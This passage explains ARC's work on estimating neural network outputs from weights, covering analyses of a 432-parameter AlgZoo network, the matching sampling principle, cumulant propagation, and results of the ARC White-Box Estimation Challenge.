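The hand-built network doesn't fill this gap, because ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. A complete neuron-by-neuron match is impossible because one network has 16 neurons and the other has 22. Both networks contain leave-one-out maxima, but the trained network errs almost five times as often, so knowing that a network uses these features is not enough to predict its accuracy.

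Rounding the weights is another source of error. Suppose the two weights into N2 were 1.02 instead of 1. If the first number in the list were the largest, the stored record would grow by 2% at each of the nine later steps and end up 20% too high. Other weights might correct this error or make it worse. ARC didn't track these errors, and they matter more for neurons like N1, which combine the outputs of several approximate neurons.

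The network sometimes has to compare numbers that are very close. In those cases, a description that gets every activation nearly right can still give the wrong answer, and those cases determine the accuracy.

ARC expects that a competitive estimate would need to combine this kind of feature analysis with the symmetry-and-regions approach that worked for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would need to carry out most of the analysis.

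### Readers' attempts

Two readers of ARC's article took up the 432-parameter network and posted their analyses in reply. The first studied N1, N6, N7 and N8, and fitted the input that each receives from the other neurons with

input ≈ a(δ) × M + b(δ) × S

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest (or zero if the second-largest is negative), and δ is how long ago the largest number appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in these inputs, but about 95% on some subsets.

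This fits well with the leave-one-out maxima. When one position is left out, the largest remaining number is always either M or S, and it is S only if the largest number was in that position. For a rounded N6, a would therefore be 0 and b would be 1 when the largest number has just appeared, and a would be 1 and b would be 0 at all other times. The new part is N8, which is not among the five neurons that ARC described.

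The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, had not looked at ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. The fit is also weak evidence of accuracy. If 0.8% of the variance is unexplained, the formula is typically off by about 9% of the input's standard deviation, which could easily change the result of a close comparison.

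The second reader, Keane, found that the network is right 100% of the time when every number except the largest two is set to zero. So the network's mistakes all depend on the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the eleven unexplained neurons contribute to it.

The network is much easier to follow when only two of the numbers in its input are nonzero. Keane described its activations as moving along a spiral while it reads the list, with the final angle showing where the second-largest number was. The output weights turn this angle into scores for the ten positions. The network also has to distinguish lists where the largest number comes first from very similar lists where the second-largest comes first. A smaller shift in the activations, about a quarter the size of the main pattern, separates these two cases.

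ARC responded by asking whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy. It thought Keane was getting close, but said a mechanistic estimate would have to derive the correlations from the weights, and Keane had only observed them.

A ReLU passes its input on unchanged when its neuron is active and outputs zero otherwise. If we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the computation is just multiplication and addition, which we can merge into a single matrix. Keane found that the set of active neurons is quite stable after the network receives a large number, and worked out such a matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

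The matrices showed that the two orders lead to quite different behaviour. When the largest number comes first, three patterns account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores. When it comes second, a single pattern accounts for 87% to 93%.

This explanation improves our understanding of the network and uses the weights much more directly than the first reader's fit. But it only describes the network on lists where all but two numbers are zero, and the network never makes a mistake on those lists. Deriving the 4.7% error rate would require calculating how the other eight numbers disturb the result when they aren't zero, including how often they change which neurons are active.

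A third response, which makes a much stronger claim, appears in the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), where a commenter presented a tool called ATLAS with a summary by Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. According to the summary, ATLAS calculates the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, as 0.953019, and shows that the network fails only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close for it to separate.

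I doubt this solves the problem. The summary gives the same figure, to six decimal places, for this calculation and for ordinary sampling. Sampling would need around a hundred billion runs to be that precise, so both figures more likely come from the same set of inputs. Sorting the errors on those inputs by rank and adding them up again would give the same total whatever the network was doing. The summary also doesn't report how much compute the calculation used or the average error over altered copies of the network, and the challenge requires both.

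### The open challenge

ARC's challenge is to design a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy with the same mean squared error as random sampling using the same compute.

In one run, the ten steps take 160 multiplications for the incoming numbers and 2,304 between the neurons, and the scores take another 160, for a total of 2,624. A thousand runs take about 2.6 million multiplications and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A method that used the same compute would have to estimate the accuracy at least as closely.

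Because the network's accuracy is known to be 95.3%, a method could simply return that number. Averaging the error over noisy copies of the network prevents this if the noise changes the accuracy significantly. Suppose the copies are right 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Always answering 80% would have a mean squared error of 0.01. Sampling matches that error with 15 runs, so the fixed answer is better only when sampling is limited to fewer runs.

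ARC considers it better to average over separately trained networks, though this takes more compute. *AlgZoo* includes five more networks with the same design, and a good method should work on those too. Testing on them would catch a method that depended on a peculiarity of one network, such as which neurons store the record.

ARC would regard success on this or most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks as a major research breakthrough.

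ARC doesn't consider the challenge solved. In the discussion under the 2026 article, Christiano, newly returned as ARC's executive director, wrote that explaining the *AlgZoo* networks would be a huge milestone and doubted that any existing interpretability method could do it. ARC's researchers already use AI systems extensively in their technical work, so a lack of AI assistance doesn't explain why the problem is still open. ARC's 2026 overview, which gives one researcher's view, says that ARC doesn't yet have a single non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate. The overview calls good toy examples a potential "huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

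How much the failure so far should count against the programme depends on which part we are judging. Christiano divides the programme into two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds.

The 432-parameter network provides little evidence about the first bet, since an explanation might exist that nobody has found. It is more relevant to the second bet, that an automatic search could find explanations, because training found these weights automatically and people have tried hard to explain them without success. However, the work described here was mostly done by hand. An automatic method that failed on networks this small would be much stronger evidence against the second bet.

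ARC has developed algorithms that estimate a network's average output without anyone studying individual neurons, but they don't yet meet this challenge. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) leaves open whether such methods can match sampling to arbitrary precision when a network's width is fixed, even if its weights are random. It describes trained networks as a key challenge that will probably require information about how training proceeded. The 432-parameter network is narrow and trained. It also reuses the same weights at every step, so errors in an estimate can build up instead of cancelling.

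## Can a network's average output be computed from its weights more cheaply than by sampling?

For wide networks with random weights and only a few layers, the average output can be estimated from the weights with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. ARC has an algorithm that does this by tracking summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers (those between the input and the output), it is roughly 10 to 100 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic.

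### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture behind this work is the matching sampling principle, which ARC set out in November 2025. The first version concerns a network M with weights θ and a random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimation algorithm G, and for every choice of weights there should be some advice π about the network's structure, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. Given this advice and any tolerance ε > 0, G should

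- take no longer than a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network,
- be mechanistic, and
- satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of sampling, which is variance/N with N = 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.01, for example, G can use as much compute as 10,000 runs of the network, and it has to be as accurate as an average over 10,000 samples typically is.

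This version fails because the advice π can contain the answer. Someone could find the average by any method and write it into π, and G would only have to copy it.

ARC's repair is to split the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and to draw the context at random after the advice is fixed. G now has to estimate the average over x for whichever context comes up:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

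For the network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, c could be the first five numbers and x the last five. If the context has 40 bits, there are about a trillion averages, too many to list in advice the size of an ordinary network, so the advice has to describe something that helps with all of them. ARC asks for accuracy on average over c because some contexts could be impossibly hard. For example, if the network runs c as a computer program, being accurate for every c would mean predicting any program's behavior without help.

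ARC's argument for the principle again relies on the idea that large coincidences have reasons, which the advice can include. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps several gates share an input, as in the three-input circuit discussed earlier, and the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, which is 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can then list the ten bits, and G can use its compute to check the combinations.

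If G can check only 512 combinations, it can treat the other 512 as evenly split. Its mean squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. This is why ARC claims only that deduction can match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

The principle would extend, at least roughly, to cleverer kinds of sampling, because a clever sampling method is itself a program with random inputs. This is a bold claim. For example, ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* says it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

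The advice is useful only if it can be found, so ARC has a "train and explain" version, in which an explaining algorithm tracks the training process and builds up the advice alongside the weights. The algorithm must take no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, an explained network would require twice the computation of an unexplained one, an increase ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

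In this version, G does not have to check that the advice is true. Training might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm would have access to this history and could include it in the advice, but might have no short proof of it.

### Problems that need no advice

A random network has no learned structure for the advice to describe, so the advice can be empty, and the network's weights can serve as the random context c. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

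ARC began with an even simpler problem, estimating the chance that a random vector x makes an angle of at most 90° with all of k random directions. This is the same as the chance that a single random layer of ReLU neurons outputs only zeros. ARC's method takes the k conditions one at a time and, after each one, replaces the running result with its best polynomial approximation of limited degree. The average of the final polynomial is the estimate. The same approach works for some random logical formulas and for the permanent of a random matrix.

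For networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply.

### What cumulants are and how weights change them

Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulant of a neuron's activation is its mean. The second-order cumulants are the variances of single neurons and the covariances of pairs. For a quantity X with mean zero, the third cumulant is E[X³], which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is

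E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])²

which is positive when extreme values contribute more than they would in a Gaussian of the same variance. Groups of three or more different neurons have joint cumulants as well. The general rule is that the average of a product equals a sum over all ways of dividing its factors into groups, with each group contributing its cumulant. For two factors, writing κ for a cumulant, this gives

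E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. For any other distribution, these higher cumulants act as corrections to a Gaussian approximation.

It is easy to follow cumulants through a matrix of weights W. If neuron i in the next layer receives the sum z_i = Σ W_ij x_j, then

mean of z_i = Σ W_ij × (mean of x_j)
covariance of z_i and z_k = Σ W_ij W_kl × (covariance of x_j and x_l)

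where the second sum runs over every pair j and l. Third-order cumulants need three weights in each term, fourth-order ones need four, and so on. This step is exact, but it gets expensive. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates because the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

### How to get past the activation function

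The activation function is harder because it bends the distribution out of shape. If the input to a ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left of a point. For a standard Gaussian this comes to φ(0), or 0.399. The formula dates from the 1990s. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, added a general series for the covariance of two neurons.

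One way to derive such a series is with a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian input z, it begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

These polynomials are convenient because any two of different degrees are uncorrelated, even if they take two different, correlated Gaussian inputs. Only terms of the same degree contribute to the covariance. If the inputs to two ReLU neurons are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

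0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and it computes

a = ReLU(x₁)
b = ReLU(½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂)
output = ReLU(a − b)

To estimate the average output from the weights:

1. **Inputs to a and b.** Both are standard Gaussians, since ¼ + ¾ = 1, and their correlation is ½.
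2. **Activations.** Both a and b have a mean of 0.399. The average of a² is ½, because ReLU keeps half of a distribution whose squares average 1, so each variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.3408. With ρ = ½, the series gives a covariance of 0.1453.
3. **Difference.** The mean of a − b is 0, and its variance is 2 × (0.3408 − 0.1453) = 0.391. The standard deviation is 0.625.
4. **Output.** If a − b were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.625 × 0.399 = 0.249.

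The true average is 0.199, so this estimate is 25% too high. Everything up to the third step is exact, and the whole error comes from treating a − b as Gaussian. a − b is exactly zero on a third of inputs, because a and b are both zero there.

Higher-order cumulants can describe part of this difference. The third cumulant of a − b is zero, because swapping a and b would change nothing, but the fourth is 0.301. The corrected estimate is

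mean ≈ Gaussian estimate + κ₃h₃/6 + κ₄h₄/24

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants, and h₃ and h₄ come from the Hermite expansion of ReLU. (They are the third and fourth derivatives of the Gaussian estimate with respect to μ.) Here h₄ is −1.63, so the correction is 0.301 × (−1.63)/24 = −0.020 and the estimate falls to 0.229. This removes about 40% of the error, and removing the rest would take cumulants of still higher orders.

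In a wide layer the problem is much smaller. Suppose the output neuron added up 100 independent differences like a − b, each multiplied by 1/10 to keep the total variance at 0.391. The fourth cumulant of the total would be 100 × (1/10)⁴ × 0.301 = 0.003, and the Gaussian estimate would be off by only about 0.0002. By the central limit theorem, sums of many small independent contributions are close to Gaussian. Neurons in a real layer are not independent, since they share the same inputs, but in a random network of width n (n neurons per layer) the correlation between two of them is typically about 1/√n.

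In a narrow network, the Gaussian assumption can cause arbitrarily large errors. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) describes a neuron that outputs 2 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The next neuron outputs α if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its true output is always 0. But a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the estimated output is about 0.023α, and α can be arbitrarily large.

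### Tracking more cumulants

ARC's algorithm repeats these steps at every layer and tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 1, it tracks the mean of each neuron and one average variance for the whole layer, which takes about as much arithmetic as two runs of the network. With K = 2, it tracks all the covariances, which takes as much arithmetic as several hundred runs for a network of width 256. Higher values of K add corrections for departures from a Gaussian.

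As K rises, the algorithm has to truncate more series, and careless truncation makes the result badly wrong. In a network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of 1/16. The first term of their covariance series is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so keeping only the first term causes an error of about 2%. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.341, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

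ARC calculates such cases separately, using what it calls power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the activations, such as the mean of a². The worked example calculated the exact variance, 0.5 − 0.399², the same way. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number that summarises the next order up, which for K = 1 is the average variance.

ARC tested whether these two corrections matter by removing them. With the corrections, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks, so doubling the width cut it to about a quarter for K = 2 and to an eighth for K = 3. Without them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

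Much of this method existed before ARC's work. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, traced cumulants through network layers and found that classification of handwritten digits depended largely on means and covariances. Kuang and Lin derived exact covariances to replace the series that Wright and colleagues had used, which makes the first three steps of the worked example exact for any network with one hidden layer. According to ARC's analysis, exact covariances between different neurons would make little difference in wide random networks, because the correlations there are small. ARC extended the method to any order, identified which terms must be kept, and proved how accurate the result is.

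### What ARC proved

ARC's two theorems apply to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, n neurons in every layer and standard Gaussian inputs. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although ARC thinks the proofs could be extended.

The error in both theorems is an average over random networks, but each estimate is for one particular network. In ARC's problem, the weights are known and the average is over inputs. Most theory of wide random networks, including that of Dunbar and Aaronson, instead fixes the inputs and averages over the weights.

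Sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² in a time proportional to

n²/ε²

because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² operations. By ARC's first theorem, cumulant propagation reaches an error of the same order in the same time, up to a constant factor. This holds as long as ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the network gets wider, which keeps K from growing without limit.

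By the second theorem, a faster version of the algorithm needs only

n/ε²

provided that ε² is also no larger than a fixed multiple of 1/n². That is a factor of n less than sampling, or 256 times less at width 256 if we ignore the constants. The condition on ε² means that the proven advantage applies only to fairly precise estimates, the kind for which sampling would need at least on the order of n² runs.

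The saving comes from never writing out the largest table of cumulants. For K = 3 the full table has n³ entries, but it is possible to store it as a sum of simple products,

T_ijk = Σ A_i B_j C_k

averaged over the possible orders of i, j and k. The algorithm keeps only the lists A, B and C and multiplies those by the weights. However, each layer adds another 6n products to the sum, so later layers take longer than earlier ones. The total time grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

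### Results at width 256

The theorems don't give the width at which the advantage appears, so ARC measured it on ReLU networks. The researchers tried widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers and values of K from 1 to 4, with five sets of random weights for each. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

| Hidden layers | Faster version of the algorithm, compared with sampling at equal compute |
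|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

These factors apply equally to error and compute, since sampling needs 1,000 times as many runs to reduce its mean squared error by the same factor. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. ARC also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling does, and it improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Results for the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

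The advantage shrinks with depth because each layer adds approximation error. ARC conjectures that the mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and the measurements roughly agree. Sampling's relative error doesn't depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured in seconds on modern GPUs, the algorithm generally did worse relative to sampling. It still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but ARC acknowledges that it often loses. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in slow Python code. The operation counts also leave out duplicate calculations that the current program performs but a better one could skip. ARC expects that more careful programming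 would bring running times much closer to what the operation counts suggest, especially for wide networks, but it has not yet done this work.

### Rare events

The algorithm's advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. The researchers took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. With K set to 3, the algorithm used about as much compute as 5,695 samples.

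With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% of the true value for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It remained the best method tested down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 57 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

The third cumulant explains much of this success, because a small departure from a Gaussian can greatly change the probability of values far from the centre even when it hardly affects an average. Suppose the input to the threshold has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1. A Gaussian would exceed 3 with probability 0.00135, and the correction κ₃h₃/6 adds 0.00059, an increase of 44%. If the neuron were a ReLU, h₃ would be zero, so the same third cumulant would not change the estimate of the mean.

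ARC's other comparisons support this. One method estimated only the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples, assumed the input was Gaussian, and did better than ordinary sampling. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples did better still, and deducing all three from the weights did best. So third cumulants help, and deducing them from the weights is more accurate than estimating them from a comparable number of samples.

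These are simple rare events, in which a nearly Gaussian quantity falls far out in its tail. A trained network might instead produce a rare output only when several specific features occur together. ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become much more important after training, and the current algorithm would drop them.

### Training a network on the estimates

An estimate of the average loss deduced from the weights can also replace sampling during training. Ordinary training measures the loss on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a dangerous event is rare enough, it may never turn up in a batch, and the network will not learn to avoid it. ARC hopes that an estimate deduced from the weights would include the event's probability from the start. It calls training with such an estimate mechanistic training.

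As a first demonstration, ARC trained a small "student" network to imitate a random "teacher". Both had four hidden layers, with 8 neurons per layer in the student and 16 in the teacher. If A and B are their outputs for the same input, the loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Cumulant propagation with K = 2 can estimate every term on the right if it treats the two networks as one larger network that receives each input twice. The researchers trained one student on this estimate for 256 steps. For comparison, they trained another in the usual way, using batches of 36 random inputs so that each step took about the same compute.

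The student trained on the estimates learned to imitate the teacher well, but slightly less efficiently than the student trained on samples. One likely reason is that sampling errors are random and tend to cancel over many steps, whereas the estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time. Another is that ARC's accuracy guarantees cover only random weights, and training moves the student's weights away from their random starting values.

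## When does sampling still do as well or better?

Outside neural networks, ARC's polynomial method from the previous section competes with sampling on several random problems. In each of them, the quantity to average is a product of k factors,

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)

The estimator knows c₁ to cₖ, which come from a random draw, and has to average over x. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, give three examples:

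- Each cᵢ is a random direction, and its factor is 1 if x points within 90° of it and 0 otherwise. The average is the chance that x lies in all k of these half-spaces.
- Each cᵢ is a random clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". The average is the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
- Each cᵢ is a row in a square table of zeros and ones, and x picks one entry from each row, never two from the same column. The average is the chance that every entry picked is a one. Multiplying it by the number of possible picks gives the table's permanent.

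Multiplying out all the factors would take exponential time, so the method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result to a low-degree polynomial after each step.

Take the two clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₃", and write true as +1 and false as −1. The first clause becomes

3/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 − x₁x₂/4

which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. To simplify, drop the last term, which has degree two. Then multiply by the second clause,

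3/4 − x₁/4 + x₃/4 + x₁x₃/4

and take the average. Each variable averages zero and its square is always 1, so only two products survive: 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 and x₁/4 × (−x₁/4) = −1/16. The estimate is 8/16, or 1/2, which is exactly right. Treating the clauses as unrelated would have given 9/16.

The dropped term would have mattered only if later clauses had linked x₁ and x₂ again. The estimator can use the distribution the clauses are drawn from to work out which terms are likely to matter for later clauses, and keep those. Cumulant propagation works the same way in a neural network, taking an exact step through each layer and then simplifying the result.

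### A contest open to any method

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Each contest entry received a network's weights and had to estimate every last-layer neuron's average activation over standard Gaussian inputs. The contest had a warm-up and two phases, which AIcrowd describes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

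| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

All three budgets allow about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The organisers used about 15,000 times as much compute, or roughly a billion runs, to find the true averages.

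The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with any share below 10% counted as 10%. Halving the number of runs in ordinary sampling doubles the error and halves the share, so over most of the range the number of runs doesn't affect the score. A formula that uses little of the budget gains from doing so, but going below 10% brings no further gain.

In Phase 1, the three best scores earned $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, with another $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. Phase 2 doubled each prize. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favoured mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling and fine-tuned constants. For the score prizes, AIcrowd planned to rerun each team's chosen entry on networks nobody had seen. The scores below come from the public leaderboards and participants' reports, so the private ranking could differ.

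### Why sampling won the deep, narrow round

When AIcrowd opened Phase 2, it reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Most of the figures in this table come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's collection of the published findings. The first row comes from *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, and the last from Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

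| Method in Phase 1 | Score in ten-millionths (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Cumulant formula with fitted corrections | 17.7 |
| Cumulant formula with compressed fourth cumulants | 16.5 |
| Random sampling | 6.5 |
| Well-spread inputs | 0.97 |
| Well-spread inputs, corrected by a formula | 0.91 |

The well-spread inputs exploit a property that these networks share with the ones in *AlgZoo*: doubling the input doubles the output. As skibidi toilet (2026) explains in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, the average then splits into two parts:

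average output = (average length of an input) × (average output over inputs of length 1)

The average length of a vector of 256 standard Gaussian numbers is a known constant, about 15.98, so only the direction of the input still needs sampling.

Random directions leave gaps in some places and bunch together in others. Several participants instead used a fixed set of 66,048 directions called a Kerdock design. In two dimensions, a similar set would have one perpendicular pair of directions at 0° and 90° and another at 45° and 135°. With their opposites, these make eight directions evenly spaced around the circle. In 256 dimensions, the design has 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different groups are about 86° or 94° apart. Adding the opposites gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions.

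That is slightly more runs than the budget covers without optimization, so participants reduced the compute per run by skipping neurons that were almost always inactive and by using a faster way to multiply matrices. An entry by kaileh57 used 46% of the budget and had about a third of the error of the grader's random sampler. According to jamesrahenry, kaileh57 also proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no set of the same size can do more than about 0.023% better unless it gives some directions negative weight or adapts to the particular network.

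Formulas did badly because their errors build up. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of jamesrahenry's survey, reports hyojun_kwon's measurement that an error in the means passes through each layer at almost its full size, so the errors of 32 layers accumulate. Tracking more cumulants helped less as networks got deeper. The gain from ARC's method with K = 3 fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, and with K = 4 the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

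Another participant, trim_qewas, replaced a formula's means and covariances with the true values at every layer to measure how much it could improve. It would have scored 0.55, ahead of both well-spread entries in the table but only about fifth on the public board at the time. So one step of the formula is accurate enough to beat well-spread inputs. The formula loses accuracy when it is repeated 32 times on means and covariances that are already slightly wrong.

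Correcting only some of those inputs can make the estimate worse. When trim_qewas supplied only the true variances, the error became 8.5 times larger, because the formula's mistakes had been partly cancelling each other. A much cruder correction worked better. A participant called pscamillo multiplied the final estimate of a formula based on means and covariances by 0.992, which cut its error to about a third. Others found almost the same number, but nobody has derived it.

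Team Puffi made the most progress on the formula. Its second entry rebuilt the fourth cumulants at each layer from a few patterns in the covariances, which cut the error of the K = 3 method by 77%. On the same networks, it was still about eight times less accurate than sampling with well-spread inputs.

### What combining them achieved

A formula that fails at layer 32 can still be accurate at layer 9, and this makes it useful for correcting a sample. Suppose the formula puts the mean of some neuron in layer 9 at 0.50, but the sampled inputs happen to give 0.52. The sample is off by 0.02 at that point. If raising this neuron by 1 typically raises an output by 0.3, then the output is probably too high by 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which can be subtracted. Statisticians call this a control variate:

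corrected output = sampled output − β × (sampled mean − formula's mean)

Team Puffi applied a version of this to well-spread inputs. According to jamesrahenry, it reduced the error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. A similar correction by hyojun_kwon at layer 6 reduced the error by a factor of 2.39.

These corrections help less when the inputs are already well spread. In a test by qi_zhang5, a simple control variate improved random sampling by a factor of 1.42 but well-spread sampling by only 1.04, because the control variate and the spreading remove much of the same error. The correction is also only as accurate as the formula's mean. Correcting at later layers would help more because they are more closely related to the output, but the formula is less accurate there.

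*A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, which samples through the first 31 layers and uses a formula for the last. *A technique census of Phase 1* scores this design at 5.0, better than random sampling but worse than good samplers that used no formula.

### Scores that did not count

ARC had warned entrants that its program for counting operations could be hacked. One participant, mliston, found that the program counted the multiplications in one operation but not the additions, which roughly doubled the budget. The entry that used this bug scored 0.86 and reached about the top dozen on the public leaderboard. But mliston disclosed the bug, declared the entry invalid and did not choose it for the final evaluation.

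Two other entries scored about 0.001 and 0.015, far better than any published method could explain. The organisers removed both when they recalculated the public board in August. One of the people who submitted them reappeared with an ordinary score of 1.34. The public networks were also unusually easy, so methods tuned on them might do worse on new networks. A participant called keenanpepper estimated that a random draw would produce a set this easy only about one time in 500.

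After the removals, an entry by ednacob led with a score of 0.18, about five times better than the best published entries. Its method was unpublished when jamesrahenry wrote the census, which includes a guess at how it worked. Each of the 129 sets of perpendicular directions produces its own estimate, and the usual method averages these with equal weight. In an experiment by andrei_bulzan, weights chosen using the true answers removed 96% of the error, and 82% of that gain held on outputs left out of the fit. The weights andrei_bulzan could deduce without the answers removed only about 1%. An entrant who had found a legitimate way to choose better weights could have gained about as much as ednacob did.

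For Phase 2, the organisers banned all computation outside the counting program.

### Where the crossover lies

The results so far concern a narrow network with many layers, but jamesrahenry compared a basic formula with random sampling at five widths and seven depths. With 12 layers, the formula did better at every width. Sampling matched it at about 24 layers for width 128 and about 32 layers for width 256. At width 1,024, sampling still did not clearly match the formula at 48 layers.

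That puts the Phase 1 networks almost exactly at the crossover, with an error ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.38). But this comparison allowed sampling only as much compute as the formula used, which is 512 runs at width 256. The contest allowed about 65,000 runs, which would make sampling's error about 127 times lower, while this formula cannot use the extra compute. The depth at which sampling overtakes a formula therefore depends on the accuracy required as well as the network's shape.

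AIcrowd made the networks in Phase 2 wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance, and the change worked. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that a cumulant formula scored 0.054 on the public board of 10 September, while sampling scored about 12, more than 200 times higher. The cumulant entry ranked tenth, and the leader scored about half as much with a method that had not been published.

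ARC's K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget, so most of 504aldo's work went into reducing the computation it needed. Every ReLU layer makes the activations a little less Gaussian, and the formula has to carry each layer's contribution through all later layers. 504aldo found that these contributions become simpler as they pass through more layers, and stored the older ones in compressed form. Dropping the older ones made the estimates far worse.

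The largest gain in accuracy after that came from the fourth cumulants. 504aldo approximated part of them as a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer, and this halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo does not know why the relationship holds. The entry uses no sampling when it runs, but it is not derived entirely from the weights, because the multipliers came from a fit to eight networks.

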